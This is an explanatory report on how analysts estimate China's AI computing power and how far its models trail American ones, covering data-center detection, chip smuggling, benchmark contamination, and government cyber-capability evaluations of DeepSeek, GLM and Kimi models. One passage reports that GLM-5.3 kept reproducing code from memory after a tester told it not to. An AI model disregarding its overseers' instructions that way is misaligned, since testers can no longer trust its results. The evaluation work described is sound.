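Horinger's rated speed is 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second. If Huawei achieved 40% of that speed on a single model for 90 days, it would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, compared with 5 × 10²⁵ in nine days. A satellite image can help analysts estimate the rated speed, but not the percentage achieved or the number of days spent on one model.

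A large cloud service is a very plausible explanation for Horinger. The site belongs to a state program to build data centers in western China, and officials say they want a nationwide computing grid that small businesses can afford. The national cloud in the stockpile example is close to actual Chinese policy.

Even a confirmed huge training run could produce a mediocre model, so analysts need to test the model itself to judge its capability.

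### The laser site at Sary Shagan

American analysts faced a similar problem with a Soviet laser site at Sary Shagan, a missile-defense test range in Kazakhstan, where satellites photographed large buildings and optical equipment. In the 1980s the Pentagon's public booklets on Soviet forces described lasers there that could be used against satellites, and an artist's drawing showed a beam shooting into the sky.

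In July 1989 the Soviet government let a group of American scientists, members of Congress and journalists visit the site. The visitors found lasers far too weak to destroy a satellite. The Soviet hosts said they used the lasers for tracking.

The analysts had been right that this was a laser research site with military aims. Russian engineers later described a program there to develop a laser weapon, but it never produced one that worked. Photographs could not show how powerful the lasers were, so analysts inferred their power from what they thought the Soviet Union was trying to build. Outsiders learned more about the lasers' power from the visit, although the hosts chose what to show. Someone who assumes that a large Chinese data center must contain a record-breaking model is making the same kind of inference as the analysts who studied the photographs.

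### What the exaflop figures count

China's industry ministry announced in April 2026 that China had 1,882 exaflops of computing power for AI by the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), reprinted from the South China Morning Post, reported that the ministry's figure was more than 6,000 times China's computing power in the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The article mentioned a possible "dark pool" of compute.

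The article also explained why the two figures are not directly comparable. The TOP500 measures calculations with 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need. AI can use much shorter numbers, which chips process many times faster. Measured in 64-bit calculations, the ministry's 1,882 exaflops would be about 120 to 230, which reduces the factor of 6,000 to roughly 400 to 700. Much of the remaining gap probably exists because the ministry counts AI computing across the whole country, while the TOP500 lists only individual machines whose owners submit results.

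The ministry's figure looks even less mysterious when converted into H100-equivalents. An H100 can perform about one million billion 16-bit operations per second. If the ministry counted 16-bit operations, as a later official figure did, 1,882 exaflops equals about 1.9 million H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had used sales records, company reports and smuggling cases to estimate that the chips inside China amounted to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents: 460,000 from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggled chips and 904,000 from Chinese chips. So the "dark pool" is about the size of the stock that outside analysts already knew about. Measured the same way as the ministry's figure, Colossus 2 alone would have more than 1,100 exaflops.

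Official counts also differ from each other. *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026) gives the National Data Administration's figure of 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025. For the end of June 2026, Xinhua reported 2,185 exaflops, specifying 16-bit operations, while the Internet Info Agency (2026) relayed a figure of 2,400 from another official body. An analyst who took the starting figure from one series and the ending figure from another would get the wrong growth rate.

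The TOP500 has also led people to underestimate China. In the November 2025 ranking, China's fastest known machine had less than 0.1 exaflops, because Chinese institutions had stopped submitting their best systems. In June, TOP500 (2026) announced that a previously unlisted Chinese machine, LineShine, had entered at number one with 2.198 exaflops. But LineShine uses only general-purpose processors, and Harold points out in *China’s LineShine tops the TOP500, and it did it without GPUs* that it won through scale rather than efficiency at AI. Its first place corrects the impression that China had no leading supercomputers, but it isn't evidence that China leads in AI.

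H100-equivalents can also mislead, because they measure only arithmetic speed. During training, a chip does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it loads. During inference, when a finished model writes an answer, the chip has to keep reading the model's weights from memory, so memory speed often matters more. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20 chips, which have slow arithmetic but fast memory. ChinaTalk converts these to only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for inference. A count in H100-equivalents therefore understates how many users China can serve with these chips, while a simple count of chips greatly overstates how much training they can do.

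### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggled chips may also lead an analyst to misjudge what is inside a data hall. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total compute, and the top of the range would be more than half.

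Epoch AI combined two approaches to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China. The first started with chips that disappeared on the way to legitimate buyers. Indictments and press investigations cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI adjusted this total for false allegations and undetected cases. It assumed that investigators detect about 25% of smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This approach gave a median estimate of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells, and gave 700,000.

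Even in the largest documented cases, it is uncertain how many chips reached China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 might be in China, but the inventory gap does not show where they went. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China.

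ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggled chips is 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. This range overlaps with Epoch AI's, but the two estimates are not independent. Both drew on an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which put the number for 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a range from under 20,000 to about 800,000. The estimates also rely on many of the same press reports and court cases. A single indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

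Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates that they rent roughly 1 million H100-equivalents (range: 600,000 to 1.8 million), which would make foreign rentals the largest single source of China's computing power. Satellite images of China don't show these chips. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents when they are included (range: 1.8 to 4.8 million). The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, puts the total at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

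A day after its first estimate, ChinaTalk published a second, which started from how much computing Chinese AI services need and also came to 2.8 million. The match depends on the author's assumption that 20% of all China's AI chips are working at any time. The author considered anything from 10% to 30% reasonable. At 10% the estimate would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

### Telling training from other uses

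The second ChinaTalk estimate gives a rough starting point for judging what an unknown data hall is used for. It puts the chips needed for inference at about 431,000 H100-equivalents and those needed for training at 128,000. If these numbers are roughly right, a working Chinese AI chip is about three times as likely to be serving users as training a model, and many other chips are idle, in reserve or not yet installed. An analyst needs more evidence to conclude that a particular hall is a training site.

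Analysts could look at how a site's power use changes over time. Koopmanschap and Barten write that data centers draw a high, steady load day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Cryptocurrency mines, cold-storage warehouses and many factories do the same. A data center that serves the public should use less power while its users sleep, whereas one training a model can continue at full load. But an operator can fill the hours of low demand with other work. Power use is therefore moderately useful evidence of a data center and weak evidence of training. Analysts would also need the electricity company's records, which a rival government is unlikely to hand over.

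Network equipment could be a better indication of whether a data center is meant for training or for running a chatbot. A large training run divides one job among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so it needs very fast connections across the whole cluster. Many separate copies of a chatbot can each run on a smaller group of chips. A large order for fast networking equipment would therefore suggest training, although a cloud company might buy the same equipment so that it could do either. Outsiders can rarely observe how the connections are used, because the traffic between chips stays inside the building.

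The type of chip is strong evidence of what a data center is for when an analyst has a delivery record or a photograph of the racks. A hall full of H20s is probably for inference, and a hall full of mining machines has nothing to do with advanced AI. Nvidia's best chips are good at both training and inference, so an analyst who finds them learns much less about the hall's purpose. The evidence is only as reliable as the analyst's guess if the chip type was inferred from the owner's purchases.

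Procurement records are most reliable for setting an upper limit on the number of chips. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that only a few companies make, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026. If an estimate from satellite images implies more Huawei chips than the memory supply allows, that estimate is probably wrong. But procurement records don't show what the buyer will do with the chips.

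Staffing is the weakest of these clues when observed from a distance. Epoch AI concluded that Horinger's Building 4 was running partly from the cars outside, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that cars only show that people are there. Knowing that a company had moved its best model developers to a project would be stronger evidence, but analysts would usually need a human source to learn it. Those developers can also run a training job from a different city than the data center.

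### How small a site analysts can find

Koopmanschap and Barten studied detection to learn whether countries could enforce a treaty limiting AI. They found that sites become much harder to detect below about 10 MW, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. The table shows their findings for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Buildings that look similar | Satellite detection |
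|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Far larger commercial buildings have similar cooling | Mostly works |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Unreliable |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Very many commercial buildings | Does not work |

A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so an array of them beside such a small building would stand out. Huawei hardware would be easier to find because it uses more power for the same compute. At Horinger's ratio of power to compute, a 10 MW site would hold only about 4,800 H100-equivalents.

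The 10 MW limit comes from a single experiment, in which Joshua Clymer tested software that looks for data centers in satellite images. The software found every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all the smaller ones. That success rate doesn't measure how often the software would mistake factories and warehouses for data centers, which matters just as much. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public ones.

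Other ways of detecting data centers have different limits. Aircraft take sharper pictures but need access to the rival's airspace. Power monitoring can catch a site that looks ordinary from above, but a 1 MW load doesn't stand out from that of a hospital or a large hotel. Sensors for vibration, sound and electromagnetic signals have to be near the building, so they are more useful for checking a suspected site than for searching a country. Sales records and informants can help find sites of any size, but a small site involves fewer people and leaves fewer records.

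Evidence from chips, data centers and electricity is less reliable when a government actively hides a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They also estimate that about a million AI chips worldwide may remain without a known owner. That is the most anyone could be hiding, and many of those chips probably belong to small companies that nobody has looked into. They reported that Epoch AI had located 15% of the world's AI chips. By December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of global AI compute, which suggests that many unlocated chips were never hidden.

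### When chips understate capability

A chip count can understate capability when algorithms improve, as it did with DeepSeek's R1. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed to train a model of a given quality halves every year. In two years, Huawei could use the existing chips at Horinger to train a model that would need four times as much compute today. Satellite images would show the same buildings and fans, and an analyst waiting for a larger site would miss the improvement.

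An analyst who judged China's AI capability by its chips alone would underestimate it. The United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, according to an Institute for Progress analysis described in *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). The institute calculated that this should put American models about 13 months ahead, but it estimates the actual lead at about 6.5 months. It attributes the difference to distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's outputs.

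## Test scores and the gap between rival models

Estimating America's actual lead, as the Institute for Progress did when it arrived at 6.5 months, requires testing the models themselves. Testers give each model the same set of tasks, called a benchmark, and report the share it solves. Results for the same model can differ widely. DeepSeek previewed V4 Pro in April 2026, and its own results put the model level with American systems about two months old. CAISI tested V4 Pro that month and found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was roughly eight months old.

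### What CAISI measured

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains and says it committed to them in advance, so it could not drop tests on which DeepSeek did well. Two were held-out benchmarks, whose questions testers keep from developers so that nobody can train a model on them. One is PortBench, which CAISI built and which requires a model to rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language. The other is the semi-private part of the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles that at most a few outside parties have seen.

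The table shows the share of tasks each model solved. Opus 4.6 is an Anthropic model that was about two months old, and GPT-5.4 mini is a cheap OpenAI model.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
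| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held-out) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79% | 63% | 46% | no result |
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |

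V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and came within three points of GPT-5.5. But it trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the cybersecurity test, none of which appear in DeepSeek's technical report.

CAISI had found a similar pattern in an earlier Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it tested in November 2025. The model scored 93% on SMT 2025, and GPT-5 scored 92%. On Cybench, a hacking test, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%.

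### How a score can overstate ability

Developers train models on text from the web, which includes old competition questions and their answers. A model trained on a question may reproduce the answer instead of working it out. Testers call this contamination, and it can happen even when developers don't intend to cheat.

V4 Pro did best on old competition questions and poorly on both held-out tests, which looks like contamination. Training concentrated on mathematics would produce much the same pattern without any leaked questions, and distillation could also cause such uneven scores. V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose challenges come from a public platform, which is evidence that contamination isn't the whole explanation.

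Testers can check for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how researchers at Epoch AI did this with the strategy game Slay the Spire. The game is nearly ten years old, so the models' training data includes a lot about it. The researchers also had the models play the sequel, which came out this year. The best models still did reasonably well, so they were not relying only on what was in their training data.

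A tester can also look at how a model reached its answers. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that the security firm Irregular asked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result. The model may therefore have remembered some flaws instead of discovering them. In another evaluation, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to.

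Reporting only some results can also mislead readers. Using only CAISI's table, DeepSeek could truthfully say that V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four benchmarks (the three in mathematics and FrontierScience), and an American official could truthfully say that it lost on the other five. One of CAISI's own charts is selective in this way. It shows the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported beside benchmarks from CAISI's suite on which V4 Pro lags, so a reader who sees only the chart will miss the tests where V4 Pro kept up.

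Another problem with the mathematics tests is that nearly every model now gets nearly everything right. PUMaC 2024 has 55 questions, and the four models in the table are within about two questions of each other. Testers call such a benchmark saturated. GPT-5.4 mini is far weaker than GPT-5.5 on PortBench, but an analyst who looked only at PUMaC would think they were almost equal. Small choices in the setup can also change scores by more than the remaining differences between models. When CAISI ran the mathematics tests in July for its assessment of GLM-5.2, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

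Scores also depend on how long a model may work. Testers usually limit this in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an experiment by Lyptus Research with OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. With two million tokens, the model had an even chance of completing hacking tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours, and raising the limit to ten million increased this to 10.5 hours. An analyst who compared one country's model at the higher limit with another's at the lower could find a gap even if the models were equally capable.

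CAISI avoided this by giving every model the same token budget and the same basic tools. But the same number of tokens can cost far more with one model than with another. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long hacking exercise cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker with $85 could run V4 Pro about 70 times, and one success might be enough. Comparing models at equal token budgets is therefore a poor way to judge what a cheap model can do for a given amount of money.

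### From scores to odds

CAISI combines the benchmarks with a method from educational testing called item response theory. Examiners use it to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. CAISI treats models as students. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability p that the model solves the task is:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

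If a model's ability equals the task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. Under the formula, the odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty, so the ratio depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI can therefore describe the gap between two models with a single number.

CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including tests beyond the nine it reported for V4 Pro. It then put ability on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, so:

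odds ratio = 3^((1260 − 800) / 200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1. V4 Pro's odds are 9 divided by 12.5, or 0.72 to 1, which is a probability of about 42%. The same gap looks very different on easier and harder tasks:

| GPT-5.5 solves the task | V4 Pro solves it |
|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 89% |
| 90% | 42% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 1% |

CAISI's July report describes the scale slightly differently, with 400 points meaning ten times the odds. The May description implies nine times, from two triplings, so it may be a rounding. On the July scale the ratio is about 14, and the 42% becomes 39%.

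Apart from the mathematics test on which GPT-5.5 made no mistakes, the largest odds ratio in CAISI's table is about 5, for cybersecurity, which is well below 12.5. This is not necessarily an error. On a test with equal numbers of the four kinds of task in the table above, GPT-5.5 would score 62% and V4 Pro 35%, and the odds calculated from those averages differ by a factor of only about three. Averaging shrinks the gap because both models solve most of the easy tasks and fail most of the hardest ones.

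CAISI gives each score a margin of 28 points either way. If the errors are independent, the odds ratio could be from about 10 to 16. V4 Pro's margin overlaps with that of GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 749, so CAISI could not be confident that DeepSeek's best model was better than OpenAI's cheap one.

The margins leave out a larger uncertainty, the choice of tests. CAISI weights the five domains equally, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test it listed, so that benchmark seems to have determined a fifth of the result. The formula also reduces a model's ability to one number. V4 Pro is nearly as good as GPT-5.5 at competition mathematics but much worse at hacking, so its score of 800 doesn't describe either ability well.

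### From odds to months

Policymakers usually hear capability lags described in months. These lags are hard to measure because developers release models at irregular intervals and two models rarely have the same score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 lists three solutions. An analyst can match the rival's model with the frontier model that scores just above it, match it with the one that scores just below it, or fit a smooth line to each side's progress and measure the time between the lines. scaling01 prefers fitted lines, which CAISI also uses.

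The lag also depends on which date is used for GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart give the model a score of 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The reported lag of six to seven months seems to run from those releases to October, when Epoch AI published the comparison. But Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August, and the lag to that date is only four to five months.

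Analysts can also convert the same score gap into different time lags. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points, or four months, on its general index. But it also found that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate gaining eight points takes about seven months. Epoch AI compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart.

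The likely reason is that progress comes in jumps. If the leader gained most of those eight points in one jump a few months ago, a rival still at the leader's earlier level is only a few months behind but much less capable. A lag can also shrink because the leader speeds up and gains the same number of points in less time. So a fall in the lag from seven months to four doesn't show that the rival's models have moved closer to the leader's in ability.

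### Objections to CAISI's result

Outsiders cannot inspect the PortBench tasks or check how CAISI scored them. A badly designed test could make a model look weak, and bad designs are common. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, it verified one, found three flawed and could not judge the other four for lack of information. CAISI could publish its tasks so that outsiders could inspect them, but developers could then train their models on them.

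V4 Pro also trailed on ARC-AGI-2, which a separate organization built, so its deficit does not depend on PortBench. UK AISI tested V4 Pro on 70 of its own hacking tasks and found it comparable to Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months before V4 Pro. This supports the finding that V4 Pro was behind but doesn't confirm the eight-month lag, because UK AISI tested only cybersecurity and found a smaller lag.

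Another objection is that a government was testing its rival's products. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It points out that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, says the center is part of its effort to advance American leadership in AI. Politicians have also used the results. Tom's Hardware reports that on 1 October 2025, a day after CAISI published its first DeepSeek tests, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "DeepSeek lags far behind". The tests did not include DeepSeek's new V3.2 model.

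CAISI has also published results that favor the Chinese models. It called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and found it cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Groups outside the American government also find that Chinese models lag. Political pressure seems more likely to affect which results the public sees, and when, than the results themselves. A former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. In an August 2026 letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), Representative Ro Khanna cites press reports that the administration had blocked CAISI from publishing some assessments. If those reports are right, the government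 can publish results selectively, as a developer can.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index seems to contradict CAISI directly. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that the index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at only 2.7%. The figure comes from public leaderboards. On Arena, one of the best known, users vote for the better of two models' answers, and the site turns the votes into ratings. A percentage difference between two ratings means very little. Ratings of 1,500 and 1,460, for example, differ by 2.7%. Subtracting 1,000 from both would raise the difference to 8% without changing how users vote. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 40-point gap means that users prefer the higher-rated model about 56% of the time.

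Two models can be close in user votes and still be far apart on hard tasks. Most people ask questions that many models answer well, so they rarely notice the tasks on which the models differ most. The Stanford figure probably indicates fairly well how satisfied ordinary users would be with a Chinese model, but it is a poor guide to whether that model could break into a secure network.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

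Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. In its July assessment, CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding. But GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly weaker on that benchmark than even the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai had published no cybersecurity results. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 level with a four-month-old American model in cybersecurity and with a six-month-old one overall.

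CAISI's estimate of the gap fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six months for GLM-5.2, but the two estimates used different sets of tests. V4 Pro had done badly on ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning benchmark, and the July report has no benchmark of that kind. Dropping that test could account for some of the improvement, so the two figures alone don't show that China was catching up.

UK AISI's results for GLM-5.2 also varied with the kind of test. On short hacking tasks, the model matched American models released four months before it. On a simulated attack on a corporate network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. The institute also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

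Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. By the next day the model had beaten the leading American models in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had "reset the AI race overnight". David Sacks, a White House technology adviser who was arguing for light regulation at the time, called the result "concerning" and warned that the United States was in danger of losing the race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

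Six days later, CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills. On ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models scored 76.2%, according to The Decoder. The American models gained full control of the target on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

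The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The institutes rightly called the assessment preliminary. Because of how Moonshot AI was hosting the model, they could run only some of their tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. As in the GLM-5.2 tests, they also switched off some safeguards on the American models, which the public cannot do. Scores on the same test can also differ between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment of that model and 24.4% in the Kimi K3 assessment two weeks later, though this three-point difference is small compared with the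 44-point gap.

The assessment showed that a lead in front-end coding was no evidence of a lead in hacking, but it did not show that Sacks was wrong about front-end coding. In his letter to Lutnick, Khanna used the same assessment to make a different point. He quoted the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but didn't mention that the model performed far below the American ones. He also wrote that Chinese models may be only three to six months behind. An official who read only Khanna's letter would probably have thought Kimi K3 was more capable than the tests suggested.

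### Newer results on GLM-5.3

The press repeated the pattern in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) appeared on the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company warned that day that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, a warning that is also good advertising.

Japan's AI Safety Institute later confirmed a large improvement, finding that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). But whether it was "nearly as good" as American models depends on the test. In Irregular's test, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-step attacks at least once. In separate evaluations, leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12.

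Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports a result in the other direction. In November the Israeli firm A Security built new web applications with hidden flaws, so no model could have trained on them. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, more than any of the five models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching the best of the five.

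Contamination cannot explain those scores, so they are better evidence of the Chinese models' ability than another high math score would be. But each application contained only 14 flaws, so the difference between 93% and 86% is one flaw per run. A Security tested no Anthropic models. It also gave every model the same list of leads to follow, and a model that is good at following leads may be worse at planning a long attack by itself. On present evidence, the best Chinese models seem close to American ones on short, well-defined hacking tasks and further behind on long ones.

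### Why months of lag do not measure military power

A model that is months behind its rivals may still be good enough for an attack. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) studied the period between the publication of a security fix for Firefox and the release that delivers it to users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Users who have not yet received a fix are vulnerable to such an attack even if an American model could have written it months earlier.

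A lead in months can also overstate the leader's military advantage. An army that takes two years to approve a model for its secure networks gets little from an eight-month lead. If its rival takes only one year to install a model, the rival's soldiers may have the better system even though their country is behind.

A test score is weak evidence of how a model would perform against an enemy that fights back. The simulated company network contained a deliberate route for the attacker and had no defenders, and the institutes did not penalize models for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's one complete attack shows that it can sometimes break into a small, poorly protected network when someone has already given it a way in. Defended military networks would be harder for every model, and the gap between the models might be larger or smaller there.

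UK AISI uses the lag more narrowly, treating the four to seven months as time for defenders to prepare before anyone can download a model with today's best hacking skills. Overestimating the rival would lead defenders to hurry unnecessarily, and underestimating it would leave them unprepared.

### Models that nobody outside has tested

Analysts date a lag from releases, but developers decide when to release. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test its safeguards, and other developers may wait much longer. The lag between what the two countries' developers actually have is:

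true lag = measured lag + time the leader held its model back − time the rival held its model back

Suppose the measured lag is eight months. If the American developer kept its model private for three months and the Chinese developer released immediately, the true lag is 11 months. If the American developer released immediately and the Chinese developer waited six months, the true lag is two months. The published scores would be the same in both cases.

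American and Chinese officials may know about their own developers' unreleased models but only the other country's public ones. An American official who compares a private American model with a public Chinese one will tend to overestimate the American lead. A Chinese official who compares public models will underestimate that lead if American developers are holding back more than Chinese developers are.

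Tests of released models cannot rule out a better model held in secret. A low score is still some evidence against one, because a company competing for customers has good reason to release its best work. It is much weaker evidence if the suspected owner is a military laboratory, which has no customers to compete for.

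## What a strong model reveals about how it was made

Testers can measure how good a released model is, but they can't learn from the score how the developer made it. Many people still infer from a strong score that the company built the model without help, for very little money, or on Chinese chips. An official who wants to forecast the next model needs to know whether that inference is true, because how the company built this model affects whether it can build another as good.

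A strong model has at least four possible explanations, and all four can apply to the same model. The developer may have found a better training method, in which case it should keep getting more out of the same chips, and so should anyone who copies the method. It may have used more compute than it admits, in which case its progress depends on getting more chips. It may have distilled a foreign model, in which case it will probably stay somewhat behind that model. Or it may have tuned its model heavily for well-known tests, in which case the model will do worse on new ones.

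### Why R1 surprised Washington

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had announced the previous September. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, traces DeepSeek to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. High-Flyer bought 10,000 Nvidia chips in 2021, before any American export restrictions, and spun off DeepSeek in 2023.

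Before OpenAI released o1, it told senior American officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up about five months later, so the estimate was accurate. According to The Washington Times (2025), OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan said the company had not expected a Chinese lab to catch up first, and called it a "jarring moment" for the US government too.

Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, although some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot since the fall of 2024. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* argues that there were signs, including glowing profiles in the Chinese press from 2023 and a large new office. DeepSeek's own publications were much better evidence, since plenty of start-ups get flattering profiles and new offices. In May 2024 it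 released a model with a memory-saving design that caught the attention of American labs. In December it released V3, the model on which it built R1, with a detailed technical report that gave readers about a month's warning.

Prejudice may have played a part. Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, told The Cipher Brief that many people in American national security still saw China simply as a thief of other countries' technology. An analyst with that view would have had little reason to read a Chinese lab's papers closely.

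### What the $5.6 million paid for

The famous cost figure of $5.576 million comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and is for V3, not R1. DeepSeek reported training V3 in 2.788 million chip hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, and assumed a rental price of $2 per chip hour. The main training took less than two months on 2,048 chips.

Outsiders can check whether so few chip hours were enough. A standard approximation for the compute in a training run is:

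training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing by the reported chip hours gives about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, a third of an H800's rated 16-bit speed, which is ordinary for a large training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a slightly different calculation and predicts 2.5 million chip hours, which is close to DeepSeek's figure.

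So the reported cost is believable for what it covers. DeepSeek wrote in the same report that it had left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), which analyzes a later Chinese model, estimates that the final training run may use a fifth or less of a project's total compute. If that also held for V3, the compute alone would have cost at least $28 million.

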